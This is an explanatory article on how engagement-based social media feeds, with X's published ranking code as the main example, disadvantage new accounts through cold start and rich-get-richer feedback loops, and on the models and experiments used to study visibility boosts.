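# New accounts in engagement-based feeds: cold start, rich-get-richer effects and visibility boosts

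## How engagement-based feeds choose what to show

A social media feed is the list of posts that people see when they open an app such as Facebook, TikTok or X. Early feeds showed everything posted by the accounts a person followed. Most large platforms now use engagement-based ranking, in which a program predicts how likely the viewer is to watch, like, reply to, share or otherwise act on each available post, and orders the posts by those predictions. The program bases its predictions on records of past engagement. New accounts have almost no such record, so they tend to rank low, which gives them few chances to build one. Platforms have tried several remedies, some of which have drawbacks for viewers, and people disagree about how far the remedies should go.

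Platforms usually count reach in impressions, each of which is one showing of a post to one viewer. Exposure is the attention a post or account gets from its position in a ranking. It is usually measured as impressions weighted by position, because people look at the top of a list more than the bottom.

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan distinguishes three models of how posts spread. In the subscription model, a post reaches the author's followers. In the network model, those followers can pass it on to their own followers. In the algorithmic model, the post is shown to the people the software predicts will engage with it, whether or not they follow the author. Platforms have moved through these models in that order over two decades, and nearly all still mix the three. A purely algorithmic feed should help new accounts because the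 author's follower count would not affect who sees a post, but real feeds don't fully achieve this.

### The stages of a feed

Suppose Ana, who joined X last week and has twelve followers, posts a video about straightening a bicycle wheel. Ben likes cycling posts but has never come across Ana. Several things have to happen before the video can appear in Ben's feed.

X is a convenient example because in 2026 it published code for "For You", the feed that its app opens by default. The README file for the May release describes the general design (X, 2026). X published many of the numerical settings in August, and the blog walkthrough *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, based on an AI-assisted reading of the August code, reports a good number of them.

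A platform starts with a pool of eligible posts. On Facebook, according to Meta's *Ranking and content*, the pool holds posts from the viewer's friends, Pages and Groups, except those flagged for breaking the rules. X's pool is wider and includes posts from accounts the viewer does not follow.

No platform can run its best model on every recent post each time someone opens the app, so a step called retrieval, which takes less computation, first cuts the pool to a few thousand candidates. X has two main retrieval components. Thunder fetches recent posts from accounts the viewer follows, and Phoenix searches the rest of the platform. Phoenix turns Ben's engagement history into a list of numbers (an embedding) and each post into another list of the same length. It then multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The posts with the largest totals become candidates. Thunder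 can bring Ana's video only to her twelve followers. To reach Ben, the video has to rank near the top of the Phoenix search, against posts from the whole platform.

X then filters out duplicates, posts Ben has already seen, posts from accounts he has blocked or muted, and posts past an age limit. The age limit is harder on Ana than on most people, because a post that starts slowly may reach it before getting much engagement.

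X then ranks the candidates with a transformer adapted from the Grok-1 language model. Transformers are the type of neural network behind chatbots. For each candidate, the model estimates how likely Ben is to take each of many possible actions. X designed the model to score each candidate independently, so Ana's video gets the same score whatever it competes with, although its place in the list still depends on the other candidates.

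After some adjustments, the system keeps the 50 highest-scoring posts, checks them again for spam, violence and similar problems, and shows 35. These final checks are stricter when the viewer doesn't follow the author. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts 26 checks that don't apply when the viewer does. Almost none of the people who might see Ana's video follow her, so it almost always faces the stricter checks.

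### The engagement score

To put the candidates in order, the system has to turn many probabilities into one number. The usual method is a weighted sum over the possible actions:

Score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

X gives this formula in the README. Likes, reposts and shares have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. The table applies four of the August weights to two posts, with invented probabilities. Velo is an imaginary cycling account with a long record and many followers.

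| Action | Weight | Velo: probability | Velo: contribution | Ana: probability | Ana: contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.06 | 0.030 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.012 | 0.060 |
| Copy link | 20 | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.001 | 0.020 |
| Report | −234 | 0.0001 | −0.023 | 0.0001 | −0.023 |
| **Score** | | | **0.117** | | **0.087** |

Velo's post ranks higher, even though the model predicts a slightly higher chance of a reply to Ana's. Reports lower each score by only 0.023 despite their large weight, because they are so rare. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the weights multiply the probability that this particular viewer will act, and that the formula has no term for likes or reports a post has already received. Some X users were therefore mistaken when they divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes.

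It has no term for an account's size or age either. Velo's advantage must come from the followers who supply candidates to Thunder, from retrieval, and from the probabilities, which the model learned from past engagement.

The weights are a human choice. Facebook (2021) said it combined its predictions according to which actions people described in surveys as meaningful. YouTube ranked videos by click-through rate until 2012, when widespread clickbait thumbnails led it to switch to expected watch time, as Narayanan recounts in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. Engagement is a sometimes poor substitute for things a platform cannot observe when it chooses a post, such as whether Ben will be glad to have seen it. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study which found that X's feed wrongly treats outrage as a sign of interest. A low score for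 Ana's video is a prediction that it will get few taps and replies and little viewing time, and the video may be better or worse than that prediction suggests.

X then reduces the score of each further post by the same author. The second post keeps 62.5% of its score and the third 43.75%, and no post keeps less than 25%. Posts from accounts that the viewer does not follow keep 75%. If Ben follows Velo but not Ana, Ana's score drops from 0.087 to 0.065 and Velo's stays at 0.117. If Velo had posted three times with the same raw score, its second post would score 0.073 and its third 0.051, so Ana's video would rank between them. When viewer and author follow each other, X also raises the reply weight for the author's original posts from 5 to 20. Other steps spread similar posts apart and occasionally move a post from a smaller account into the middle of the feed as a trial.

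In the README, X says it has eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". This fairly describes the model's inputs, but after the model runs, numbers set by hand still have a considerable effect on which posts are shown.

### What X has not published

Twitter published some of its ranking code in 2023, but Messing's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* called it highly redacted and incomplete. The current series of code releases began on 20 January 2026, after Elon Musk, who controls X, promised to publish monthly, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The 13 August release added the weights and the filtering systems and made the codebase 10 to 15 times larger, according to the TechCrunch report reproduced in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

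Outsiders still cannot reproduce Ben's feed. *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the August code, lists the main omissions: the trained parameters and search indexes of the live Phoenix model, the prompts for the system that classifies content, the advertising auction, the code that assembles a user's history, and several cutoffs. X does supply a miniature trained version of Phoenix that anyone can use to run the procedure, but it does not produce the live model's predictions. For new accounts, the missing parameters matter most. The public weights show how much a predicted reply counts, but the parameters determine whether the model predicts too few replies to people it has no data on.

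The settings also keep changing. The X user Peter Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* (2026), reports that by early December the weight on a like was 0.708, and that the weight on "not interested" had changed from −43.2 in August to −55.72. Mick also found that one switch for a new penalty was missing from the public code, so readers could not tell whether the penalty was active. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports that Musk announced in July that outside reviewers would be able to check the running system against the published code. Without such a check, the code is good evidence of how X designed its feed but weaker evidence of what the feed does on a given day.

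### Three kinds of cold start

Engineers use the term "cold start" for a lack of past data, and it can affect a viewer, a post or an account.

When Ben first joined, the system had no history to predict what he would like, a problem known as the cold start of a new viewer. X's code includes one possible response, which is off by default. For brand-new viewers, it multiplies the scores of strangers' posts by 0.00001, so these viewers see little except posts from accounts they chose to follow.

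Every new post, including Velo's, starts with no likes, replies or viewing times. But the model can use reactions to Velo's earlier posts, and Velo's followers will quickly provide the first reactions to the new one.

A new account has neither advantage. Ana's video is new, any earlier posts reached almost nobody, and twelve followers will not produce much data.

A viewer's cold start mainly affects what that person sees for a while. The other two kinds affect who gets an audience, which is what matters for newcomers, and they need different remedies. A scheme that gives every new post some extra exposure helps Velo as well as Ana, and if Velo posts five times a day and Ana once a week, it helps Velo more.

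### Measuring concentration

Exposure is concentrated when a few accounts hold most of it. The simplest measure is the share that goes to the top 1% of accounts. It is easy to grasp, but it ignores how the other 99% divide the remainder. The Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes, covers the whole distribution:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

Here xᵢ is the number of impressions of account i, n is the number of accounts and x̄ is the average number of impressions per account. G is the average difference in impressions between two accounts drawn at random, divided by 2x̄. It is 0 if all accounts get the same number of impressions and comes close to 1 if one account out of very many gets them all.

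Two imaginary feeds each have 100 accounts and 10,000 impressions. In feed P, one account gets 4,600 impressions, nine get 400 each and ninety get 20 each. The top 1% holds 46%. The average gap is about 152 and the average account has 100 impressions, so G is 152/200, or 0.76. In feed Q, one account gets 5,050 impressions and the other ninety-nine get 50 each. The top 1% holds 50.5% and G is 0.50. Q is therefore more concentrated than P when measured by the top 1%'s share, but much less concentrated when measured by G. An account starting at the bottom would get 50 impressions in Q, compared with 20 in P.

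Both figures depend on which accounts are included. Adding thousands of dormant accounts with no impressions raises the Gini coefficient, even though nothing has changed for anyone who posts. Neither figure measures turnover. A feed where a different account gets the most impressions each week can have the same weekly Gini coefficient as a feed where the same account always does, but newcomers have far better prospects in the first feed.

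The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites a 2022 paper on how views are spread across a single account's videos. The top 20% of an account's videos get 76% of its views on TikTok and 73% on YouTube. Narayanan's impression is that this inequality grows as algorithms take over from subscriptions and networks. These figures don't measure how unequally views are divided among creators.

### Three grounds for giving a new account more exposure

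If Ben follows neither Velo nor Ana, Velo's video ranks first, with a raw score of 0.117 to Ana's 0.087. If the platform multiplies Ana's score by 1.35, Ana's video moves to the top. Most people would call that a boost. A platform might do this for three quite different reasons, each with different drawbacks.

The score may be wrong. Suppose the model predicts a reply rate of 1.2% for posts like Ana's, but the real rate is 2%. With the correct rate, her video would score 0.127 and rank above Velo's. Giving new posts extra exposure to correct a systematic underestimate is **prediction correction**. It raises engagement because it fixes a ranking mistake. Justifying it requires evidence that the model routinely underestimates new posts, but no theory of fairness.

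Alternatively, 0.087 may be right on average while individual posts vary a lot. Suppose one in five would score 0.20 if the platform knew more about them, and the rest 0.058. Showing such a post partly to learn how good it is counts as **exploration**. Each impression taken from Velo loses 0.03 points in expectation, so a trial of 100 impressions loses 3. If the trial reliably identifies the good posts, and each of those then replaces a post like Velo's in 1,000 later impressions, the gain is about 83 points per good post. Averaged over all the posts on trial, that is 17 points per post, well above the 3 lost. With a noisier trial or a smaller later audience, exploration might not be worthwhile. The reason to explore also ends at graduation, the point at which a post has enough engagement data for the platform to rank it without special treatment.

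Finally, the platform may have plenty of data and know that the video is worth 0.087. Putting it above Velo's then loses 0.03 points every time and yields no useful information. This is an **equity boost**, meaning exposure that an account gets because it is new or small, beyond what corrected prediction and exploration justify. A platform might think that newcomers deserve an audience, fear that they will leave without one, or want viewers to meet a wider range of people. Those may be good reasons, but they don't follow from the engagement score, so whoever proposes the boost has to argue for them separately and accept the loss in points.

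All three could look the same in the code, as a multiplier of 1.35 for small accounts, but evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others. If engagement rises after a platform introduces such a multiplier, it is probably because the model had been underestimating newcomers or because the trials turned up good posts. That would not justify keeping the multiplier for small accounts whose appeal the model already predicts correctly.

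## Why exposure builds up on established accounts

Ana's video starts out ranked below Velo's, so fewer people see it and it collects fewer likes, replies and minutes of viewing. When X next trains its model, the data holds plenty of reactions to Velo's videos and almost none to Ana's, so the new predictions will probably favour Velo again. This is a feedback loop in which exposure produces the engagement data that determines later exposure.

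If the first prediction was right, the loop isn't unfair to Ana. But it can also leave a wrong prediction uncorrected, because the platform gathers little evidence that people would like a video when few of them see it. A video that nobody saw and a video that nobody enjoyed can both have zero likes, so the platform can't tell them apart by counting likes alone.

### Where the head start comes from

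Followers are the most visible cause. Suppose Velo has 40,000 followers, 5% of them see a new video in the first hour, and 10% of those viewers like it. Velo then has 200 likes after an hour. At the same rates, Ana, who has 12 followers, would get an average of 0.06 likes, which usually means none.

Other causes lie in the ranking system. *PinEqualizer* (Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes several from Pinterest, where people save images called Pins to themed boards. Past engagement counts predict future engagement so well that a model can rely on them too heavily. It then predicts too little engagement for new posts and too much for old ones. This could happen if most of the posts with no saves in the training data were old ones that people had passed over. The model would predict low engagement for any post with no saves, even one that is ten minutes old.

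New posts also make up a small part of the training data, so errors on them barely affect the model's average accuracy. Low predictions then keep new posts out of view, which makes data on them even scarcer. Gudmundsson and colleagues say simply giving more weight to the few available examples does not solve this.

In a post's first hours, the model may have no description of its image, because Pinterest needs heavy computation to turn an image into an embedding. Filling the gap with a crude default value can push the post well down the ranking. Retrieval also favors established posts. One of Pinterest's methods starts from a Pin the viewer liked and moves at random through the boards that people saved it to, collecting other Pins on the way. It is more likely to reach a Pin saved to hundreds of boards, which lies on many such paths, than a new Pin, which lies on almost none.

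These causes can operate in different parts of a platform at the same time. In Pinterest's "Related Pins" feed, new posts reached the final ranking about as often as old ones, but most then fell below the cutoff. In its search engine over the same period, retrieval failed to fetch relevant new posts. This is one company's account of its own system, and it does not give the size of the underestimate, but engineers who could inspect the whole system found a bias against new posts at several stages.

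People click more on items near the top of a list, so a high position adds to whatever lead an account already has. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) approximates observed click rates in a simulation, discussed below, by weighting the item at rank n by n^(−0.8). The second item then gets 57% of the weight of the first, and the tenth gets 16%. *The Few-get-richer* (Germano, Gómez and Le Mens, 2019) estimates from an experiment with a list of 20 buttons that moving up one place multiplied a button's chance of a click by 1.22. At that rate, the tenth button is 17% as likely to be clicked as the first.

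Position can also bias the model's ratings. Suppose two equally good posts appear first and tenth in a feed, and anyone who looks at either has a 10% chance of clicking it. If everyone looks at the first post but only 16% look at the tenth, the platform records click rates of 10% and 1.6%. A model that ignores position will rate the first post about six times as highly as the tenth.

### Preferential attachment

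Researchers studied this kind of growth long before social media. In *On a class of skew distribution functions*, Simon (1955) observed that similar lopsided distributions appear in very different data, such as how often each word occurs in a text and how many papers each scientist publishes. He conjectured that a similar random process lay behind them. In his model of a text, which Ferrer i Cancho and Servedio restate, the next word is a new one with a fixed probability. Otherwise it repeats an old word, chosen with probability proportional to how often that word has already appeared.

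Barabási and Albert, in *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks*, applied the idea to networks in 1999 and called it preferential attachment. Their network grows by one member at a time. Each newcomer makes m links to existing members, and the probability that a given link goes to member i is

Π(kᵢ) = kᵢ / Σⱼ kⱼ

where kᵢ is the number of links that i already has. A member who joined at time tᵢ has on average m(t/tᵢ)^0.5 links at time t. Someone who joined when the network had 1% of its present members therefore has ten times as many links as someone who joins today, though the model contains no differences in quality. The share of members with k links falls off as 1/k³, a power law, so a few members have enormous numbers of links. When Barabási and Albert let newcomers link to anyone with equal probability, such highly connected members practically disappeared.

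*Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) notes that researchers often take a power law as evidence of preferential attachment. This inference would be weak for social media, since large differences in talent or effort could also produce a lopsided distribution of followers.

### A newcomer against an incumbent

A simpler model, the Pólya urn, named after the mathematician George Pólya, shows how much an early lead matters. The urn holds one ball for every engagement an account has had, with a different colour for each account. Each new engagement corresponds to drawing a ball at random and returning it with another of the same colour, so an account's probability of getting the next engagement equals its current share.

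Suppose the newcomer starts with *a* engagements and the incumbent with *b*. Pemantle (2007) explains in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* that, in the long run, the newcomer's share settles at a random value. This value follows the Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution, whose density at *x* is proportional to *x*^(*a*−1)(1−*x*)^(*b*−1).

If a newcomer starts with 1 engagement and an incumbent with 9, and their posts are equally good, the newcomer's long-run share of engagement follows Beta(1, 9), with density 9(1−x)^8. The probability that the newcomer ends with more than half is (1/2)^9, or about 0.2%. If the newcomer gets 4 extra engagements at the start, its long-run share follows Beta(5, 9), and that probability rises to 1,093/8,192, or about 13%.

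In the first case, the newcomer's expected share stays at 10% however long the process runs. So a loop that distributes engagement strictly in proportion to existing engagement keeps the relative gap the same on average, but early luck permanently affects each account's share.

Extra engagements raise an account's expected share much more when they come early. Four of them raise it from 10% to 36% when the account trails 1 to 9, but only to 10.4% when it trails 100 to 900. A platform can't hand out engagements directly, but it can give a video more impressions. If 6% of viewers like Ana's video, four likes take about 67 impressions.

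### When the leader gets more than its share

In many settings, the leading account's advantage in getting new engagement grows faster than its lead in past engagement. In a model of this, each account gets the next engagement with probability proportional to its past engagement raised to a power r. The Pólya urn is the case r = 1. With r = 2, an incumbent that leads 9 to 1 gets the next engagement with probability 81/82 instead of 9/10.

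According to *Balls-in-bins with feedback and Brownian Motion*, when accounts are equal in quality, their shares even out over time if r is below 1, but one account ends up with all but a negligible fraction of the total if r is above 1. Oliveira's *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback* adds that in the second case, one account receives every new engagement after some finite time. An account that holds more than half when the totals are already large will very probably keep its lead. Economists call this lock-in, and it can favor an inferior product. Pemantle recounts how the economist W. Brian Arthur used urn models like these to explain why one technology wins a market, as VHS did over Betamax.

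A ranked list locks in a lead somewhat differently, because the leader gets the top slot whether it leads by one engagement or a thousand. If two accounts are equally good and the second slot gets 57% as many clicks as the first, the leader gets 64% of new engagements. The table compares the newcomer's chances of ending up ahead under each rule.

| Rule for the next engagement | Newcomer starts 1 to 9 | Newcomer starts 5 to 9 | Long-run outcome |
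|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to past engagement (r = 1) | 0.2% | 13% | Shares settle at a random level |
| Proportional to its square (r = 2) | Under 0.001% | 3% | One account gets everything |
| 64% to whoever is ahead | 0.6% | 5% | Leader's share settles at 64% |
| Proportional to its square root (r = 0.5) | – | – | Both shares approach 50% |

Four early engagements help under the first three rules, but they help least where the leader's advantage is steepest. None of the rules describes a real feed exactly. X's formula, for example, does not count past likes directly. The urn is most accurate where past counts affect the ranking, directly or through a model that depends on them.

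### When quality differs

*Popularity Signals in Trial-Offer Markets with Social Influence and Position Bias* (2015) adds quality and position to the same model. Each product i has a quality qᵢ, which is the chance that someone who tries it buys it, and a fixed slot with visibility vᵢ. The chance that i makes the next sale is proportional to vᵢqᵢφᵢ^r, where φᵢ is its current market share. For r below 1, the shares converge to

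φᵢ = (vᵢqᵢ)^(1/(1−r)) / Σⱼ (vⱼqⱼ)^(1/(1−r))

The formula no longer includes the starting position, so with r = 0.5 and equal slots, a newcomer twice as good as the incumbent ends up with four times the incumbent's share, however large the incumbent's initial lead. With r = 1, the product with the highest vᵢqᵢ eventually takes the whole market. With r above 1, a worse product can take the market because of early events.

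The result for r = 1 favors better newcomers, but they can take an extremely long time to catch up. If the newcomer again starts with 1 engagement and the incumbent with 9, their slots are equal, and both follow the average path, which leaves out luck, a newcomer who is twice as good catches up when each account has 81 engagements. A newcomer who is 10% better catches up when each has about 31 billion. Slots also matter, because visibility and quality multiply each other. If the incumbent keeps the top slot and the second slot gets 57% as many clicks, the newcomer has to be about 74% better to break even.

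New members of varying quality keep joining real platforms. In *First to Market is not Everything*, Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2007) analysed a form of preferential attachment in which members gain new links in proportion to their quality multiplied by their existing links. They found three regimes: one favours whoever came first, one makes the better members richer, and one rewards innovation. Which regime applies depends on how quality is distributed, so preferential attachment does not by itself guarantee that early arrivals win.

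### Few get richer

The models so far assume that everyone has the same tastes. When tastes differ, ranking by popularity can help a newcomer who offers something rare. Suppose a list has 3 posts about bicycle repair and 17 about racing. Repair enthusiasts spread their clicks over only three posts, so each one collects many clicks and rises. Once the posts are near the top, people with no preference click on them too. Germano and colleagues call this the few-get-richer effect. They proved that a small class of items can attract more clicks in total than the same class would if it were large. The proof requires that most people have no strong preference between the classes and that the class is small enough. With 20 items and their estimate of how position affects clicks, the proof covers a class of up to nine.

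An experiment tested the idea on 786 people, who each chose one of 20 buttons that led to pictures of cats or dogs. The dog buttons started at the bottom. In half the conditions the order stayed fixed, and in the other half the buttons moved up as they gained clicks.

| Number of dog pictures | Share of clicks on dogs, fixed order | Share of clicks on dogs, ranked by clicks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 71% |
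| 8 | 40% | 76% |
| 12 | 37% | 69% |
| 17 | 44% | 53% |

With ranking by clicks, three dog pictures drew more clicks than seventeen did. Their share of clicks did not fall steadily as the number of dog pictures rose, which the researchers attribute to an unusually large number of dog lovers in the group that saw eight. When they simulated groups with identical tastes, the share fell steadily from 75% to 47%. The evidence is still thin, because each condition ran only once, with about 100 people. Also, 55% of all participants called themselves dog people, so the dog pictures were rare but not unpopular.

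The effect can help a new account in an underserved niche get past larger accounts, but it doesn't help one that posts racing clips when thousands of others already do. Germano and colleagues warn that it could also lift a few sites with false news if enough people seek them out.

### Simulated feedback loops

Equations cover only simple cases, so researchers also simulate populations of users and recommenders. In an influential early simulation by Chaney and colleagues, each of 100 users picked one item per round based on personal taste and the item's place in the list, and ten new items arrived every round. The researchers compared several recommenders trained once with the same recommenders retrained after every round.

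When the recommenders were trained only once, users' choices became slightly more alike than they would have been under ideal recommendations, but the effect faded. When they were retrained repeatedly, all except a random recommender kept making users' choices more alike than their tastes warranted, with no corresponding benefit to users. Matrix factorization, which infers tastes from who chose what, also spread choices less equally across items (a higher Gini coefficient) than content filtering, which matches users to an item's attributes. That fits Pinterest's experience that engagement history favours old posts. But the simulation mixed some new items into everyone's list, so it did not test what happens to items that start with no exposure.

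*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) modelled an online shop that regularly retrained its recommender on new purchases. Individual shoppers bought a wider range of products, but with most recommenders, total demand became more concentrated on a few products. For example, if a thousand people with separate hobbies all start buying the same bestseller as well, each person's range widens while the bestseller's share of sales grows. A more varied feed for each viewer therefore doesn't prove that new accounts are doing better.

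Jaoua, Pagan and colleagues (2025), in *The Order of Recommendation Matters*, simulated creators instead of products. All viewers ranked the creators' quality the same way. In each round, the platform recommended one creator to each viewer, with a probability proportional to the creator's follower count plus one. The viewer followed that creator only if they were better than everyone the viewer already followed. The researchers called the result fair to a creator who ranked at least as high in followers as in quality, so the third-best creator had to finish third or higher. Across 20,000 runs, the creator with the worst odds got a fair result only 57% of the time.

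When the platform recommended creators entirely at random, the figure was 58%. Removing the advantage of popularity barely changed the figure because the order in which viewers saw the creators still mattered. A viewer who happens to see the best creator first will never follow the second-best. But the measure is based only on rank, so it may not reflect a change in how far ahead the leaders are.

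By 2026 some simulations used language models as viewers. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) gave each simulated viewer a persona, a memory and the ability to reflect on past choices. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) points out that simulations depend on assumptions that may not hold elsewhere, and that modelling choices strongly affect the results. Greater realism does not remove this problem. Simulations are good evidence that repeated training can concentrate exposure, but they can't show how much of the concentration on TikTok or X comes from the loop. Experiments in which real people choose among the same songs or posts in separate groups come closer to answering that question.

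### Feeds based on interests

An interest-based feed such as TikTok's depends less on follower counts, but the loop remains. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, such systems essentially look at how users similar to the viewer engaged with similar posts. For a brand-new post, the platform has to judge similarity mainly from the content. As reactions come in, it relies more on which people engaged. The system still relies mainly on records of past behaviour, and established accounts have more of them.

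In the urn model, an interest-based feed replaces one large contest with many small ones. Suppose only 2 of Velo's 9 past engagements came from people interested in repairs, and Ana's single engagement also came from someone interested in repairs. Among those viewers, Ana starts with 1 engagement to Velo's 2, instead of 1 to 9, and her chance of ending up ahead rises from 0.2% to 25%. If she gets ahead, the next person to post about straightening wheels will have to compete with her record.

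## How much of success is quality, luck or the algorithm

Velo gets far more attention than Ana. Velo's videos may be better, Velo may have had a lucky start, or X's ranking may have enlarged a small lead. A high Gini coefficient fits all three explanations. If quality explained the whole gap, there would be no cause for complaint, because better accounts should draw more attention.

Experiments suggest that quality sets loose limits on success. The best entries rarely fail and the worst rarely do very well, at least when everyone can see all of them. Within those limits, early luck has a large effect, and ranking entries by popularity increases it. It is far less certain how much ranking adds to the effect of luck on real platforms.

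Nobody can divide an account's success into percentages, because the causes multiply. If viewers are twice as likely to like Velo's videos as another account's, and X shows Velo's to twice as many people, Velo gets four times as many likes. Removing either advantage halves the ratio, so neither accounts for a definite part of the gap. Researchers can instead rerun the same contest with different luck, or keep the viewers the same and change the ranking.

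### Eight copies of one market

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts used a website called Music Lab to offer 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 participants, most of them recruited from a website for teenagers. Participants could listen to, rate and download the songs. One group saw only the names of the songs and bands. Everyone else entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every world started with the same songs and no downloads, so differences between worlds came from chance and from people's reactions to it.

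The researchers measured a song's quality by its appeal to the group that saw no download counts and so didn't know what others had chosen. Quality here means appeal to this audience, which is narrower than musical merit.

The researchers ran two versions. One scattered the songs over a grid in a random order for each person. The other listed them in a column with the most downloaded at the top, much as a simple popularity feed would. In both versions, visible download counts made downloads more unequal in all eight worlds than in the group without counts. The effect was stronger in the column, where the counts also decided each song's position.

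To measure luck, the researchers compared each song's share of downloads across worlds. If a song took 10%, 3% and 2% in three worlds, the gaps between pairs of worlds would be 7, 8 and 1 percentage points, averaging 5.3. Some variation would arise even without influence, because different people like different songs. The researchers therefore split the group that saw no counts into random halves 1,000 times and measured the gaps between the halves. The gaps between worlds were larger than these, and ranking songs by popularity widened them further.

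Better songs did better on average. The best never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. Songs of middling quality varied most in rank. The best songs' share of downloads was the hardest to predict, because it could be moderate or enormous.

These results suggest that if Ana's video is about as good as most, luck will strongly affect how popular it becomes. The results are less reassuring than they seem if her video is superb, because all 48 songs were on a page that every participant saw, while X may show Ana's video to almost nobody.

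The size of the effects does not carry over to social media either. Salganik and colleagues expected influence to be far stronger in real markets, where there are advertising, reviews and many more songs, and people can talk to each other. But everyone in a given world of the experiment saw the same download counts, whereas posts in personalised feeds compete for many smaller audiences.

### Turning the ranking upside down

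A later experiment, *Leading the Herd Astray*, tested whether false popularity could become real. In a similar market with 12,207 participants, the researchers inverted the songs' displayed popularity, so the least popular song appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs recovered their popularity in the long run. The inversion also weakened the link between a song's appeal and its popularity, and reduced total downloads.

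The sociologist Arnout van de Rijt describes how such a recovery can happen in *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*. Many people follow the crowd, but some choose what they think is best. Their choices give later people a reason to make the same choice, until the better option takes the lead.

Suppose 30% of listeners always choose the better of two songs, 10% always choose the worse one and 60% copy an earlier download picked at random. If the better song has 1 of the first 10 downloads, the next listener chooses it with probability 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 36%, so its share tends to rise from 10%. It eventually settles at 75%, whatever the starting share. On the average path, the better song catches up after about 109 downloads in total. If it starts with 100 downloads out of 1,000, catching up takes about 10,900. If everyone copied, this would be the urn model, in which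 early luck has a permanent effect.

The inverted market is evidence against making new posts look popular when they are not, because middling songs kept much of their false advantage and listeners found fewer songs they wanted. It is weaker evidence against giving new posts more impressions, since a platform can show Ana's video to more people without inflating its like count.

### Small early gifts

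Even one vote can affect how later users rate a comment. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, in *Social influence bias* (2013), ran an experiment on a news-sharing site similar to Reddit, where users vote comments up or down. They randomly gave some comments an upvote and others a downvote, and left the rest alone. According to MIT News, the experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months. The next person to see a comment with the added upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it, and its final rating was 25% higher on average.

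Because the comments that got the vote were chosen at random, the two groups were equally good on average, so quality can't explain the 25% difference. The added downvotes had no lasting effect because they led to more downvotes but also to enough corrective upvotes to cancel them out.

An added vote could work by changing people's opinions or by attracting more favourable voters. Taylor (2013), one of the researchers, reports in a summary of the work, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, that the added votes drew attention and increased voting overall. The team found little evidence that the added votes attracted a different kind of voter, and concluded that changed opinions explain at least part of the effect.

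The effect also depended on the topic, appearing under politics, business, and culture and society, but not under economics, IT, fun or general news. Duncan Watts, one of the Music Lab researchers, told MIT News that the asymmetry between upvotes and downvotes might reflect a general positive bias on that site. So the 25% figure is a poor guide to what one early like would do for a cycling video on X.

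In 2014, van de Rijt and three colleagues gave money to randomly chosen Kickstarter projects, favourable ratings to reviews on Epinions, awards to Wikipedia editors and signatures to petitions on Change.org. The recipients went on to have more success than those who received nothing, but larger gifts did not bring much more later success than small ones.

The urn model has a milder form of these diminishing returns. When a newcomer trails 1 to 9, the first extra engagement raises its expected share by 8 percentage points and the fourth by 5. If the same holds for exposure, a platform with a fixed number of extra impressions would do better to spread them across many accounts than to concentrate them on a few. But the four experiments tested money and public approval, and impressions may work differently, because a post that nobody has reacted to after five showings may still need hundreds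 more before the platform can judge it.

### What creators' earnings can show

Data from real platforms cover the actual feeds, but usually without random assignment. Strauss, Yang and Mazzucato (2025), in *“Rich-Get-Richer”?*, examined 2018, 2021 and 2024 earnings data from Patreon, a site where fans pay creators directly. They compared creators on Instagram, Twitch, YouTube, Twitter, Facebook and Patreon itself, and found that earnings followed a power law with an exponent of about 2.

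In the usual convention, an exponent of 2 means that creators who earn more than $10,000 a month are a tenth as common as those who earn more than $1,000. Preferential attachment in Barabási and Albert's model produces an exponent of 3, which would make them a hundredth as common. Earnings were more unequal on Instagram and YouTube than on Twitter and Patreon, where creators in the middle earned more.

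Strauss and colleagues take this as a sign that powerful recommendation systems favour top earners at the expense of the middle. The data are consistent with that, but they can't isolate the algorithm's effect. Instagram may attract more hobbyists who earn a few dollars a month, which would lower its median and widen its distribution under any ranking. Talent, effort and fans' willingness to pay could also differ between platforms. An exponent also doesn't show whether the same creators stay at the top from year to year, which matters a great deal to a newcomer.

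### Audits of real feeds

Outsiders can study a feed's ranking more directly by recording what it displays. In *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2026), Chan, Choi and colleagues studied r/popular, a Reddit feed that shows every user the same list of currently active posts. They recorded its top 100 posts every two minutes for 11 months and analysed 10,000 of them. They then compared similar posts that differed in how many comments they had just received, or in whether they had just moved up the list.

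Posts with more recent comments stayed on the feed longer and climbed higher, and posts that climbed then received more comments, which is a feedback loop on a real platform. But matching similar posts is less reliable than random assignment, because something other than ranking, such as a dramatic turn in a news story, could bring a burst of comments and more interest later. The audit also covered only posts that had already reached the top 100.

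*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) compares each participant's ranked Twitter feed with a chronological feed from the same moment. It uses feeds collected in February 2023, before Twitter became X. The main comparison covers 376 Americans, half left-leaning and half right-leaning.

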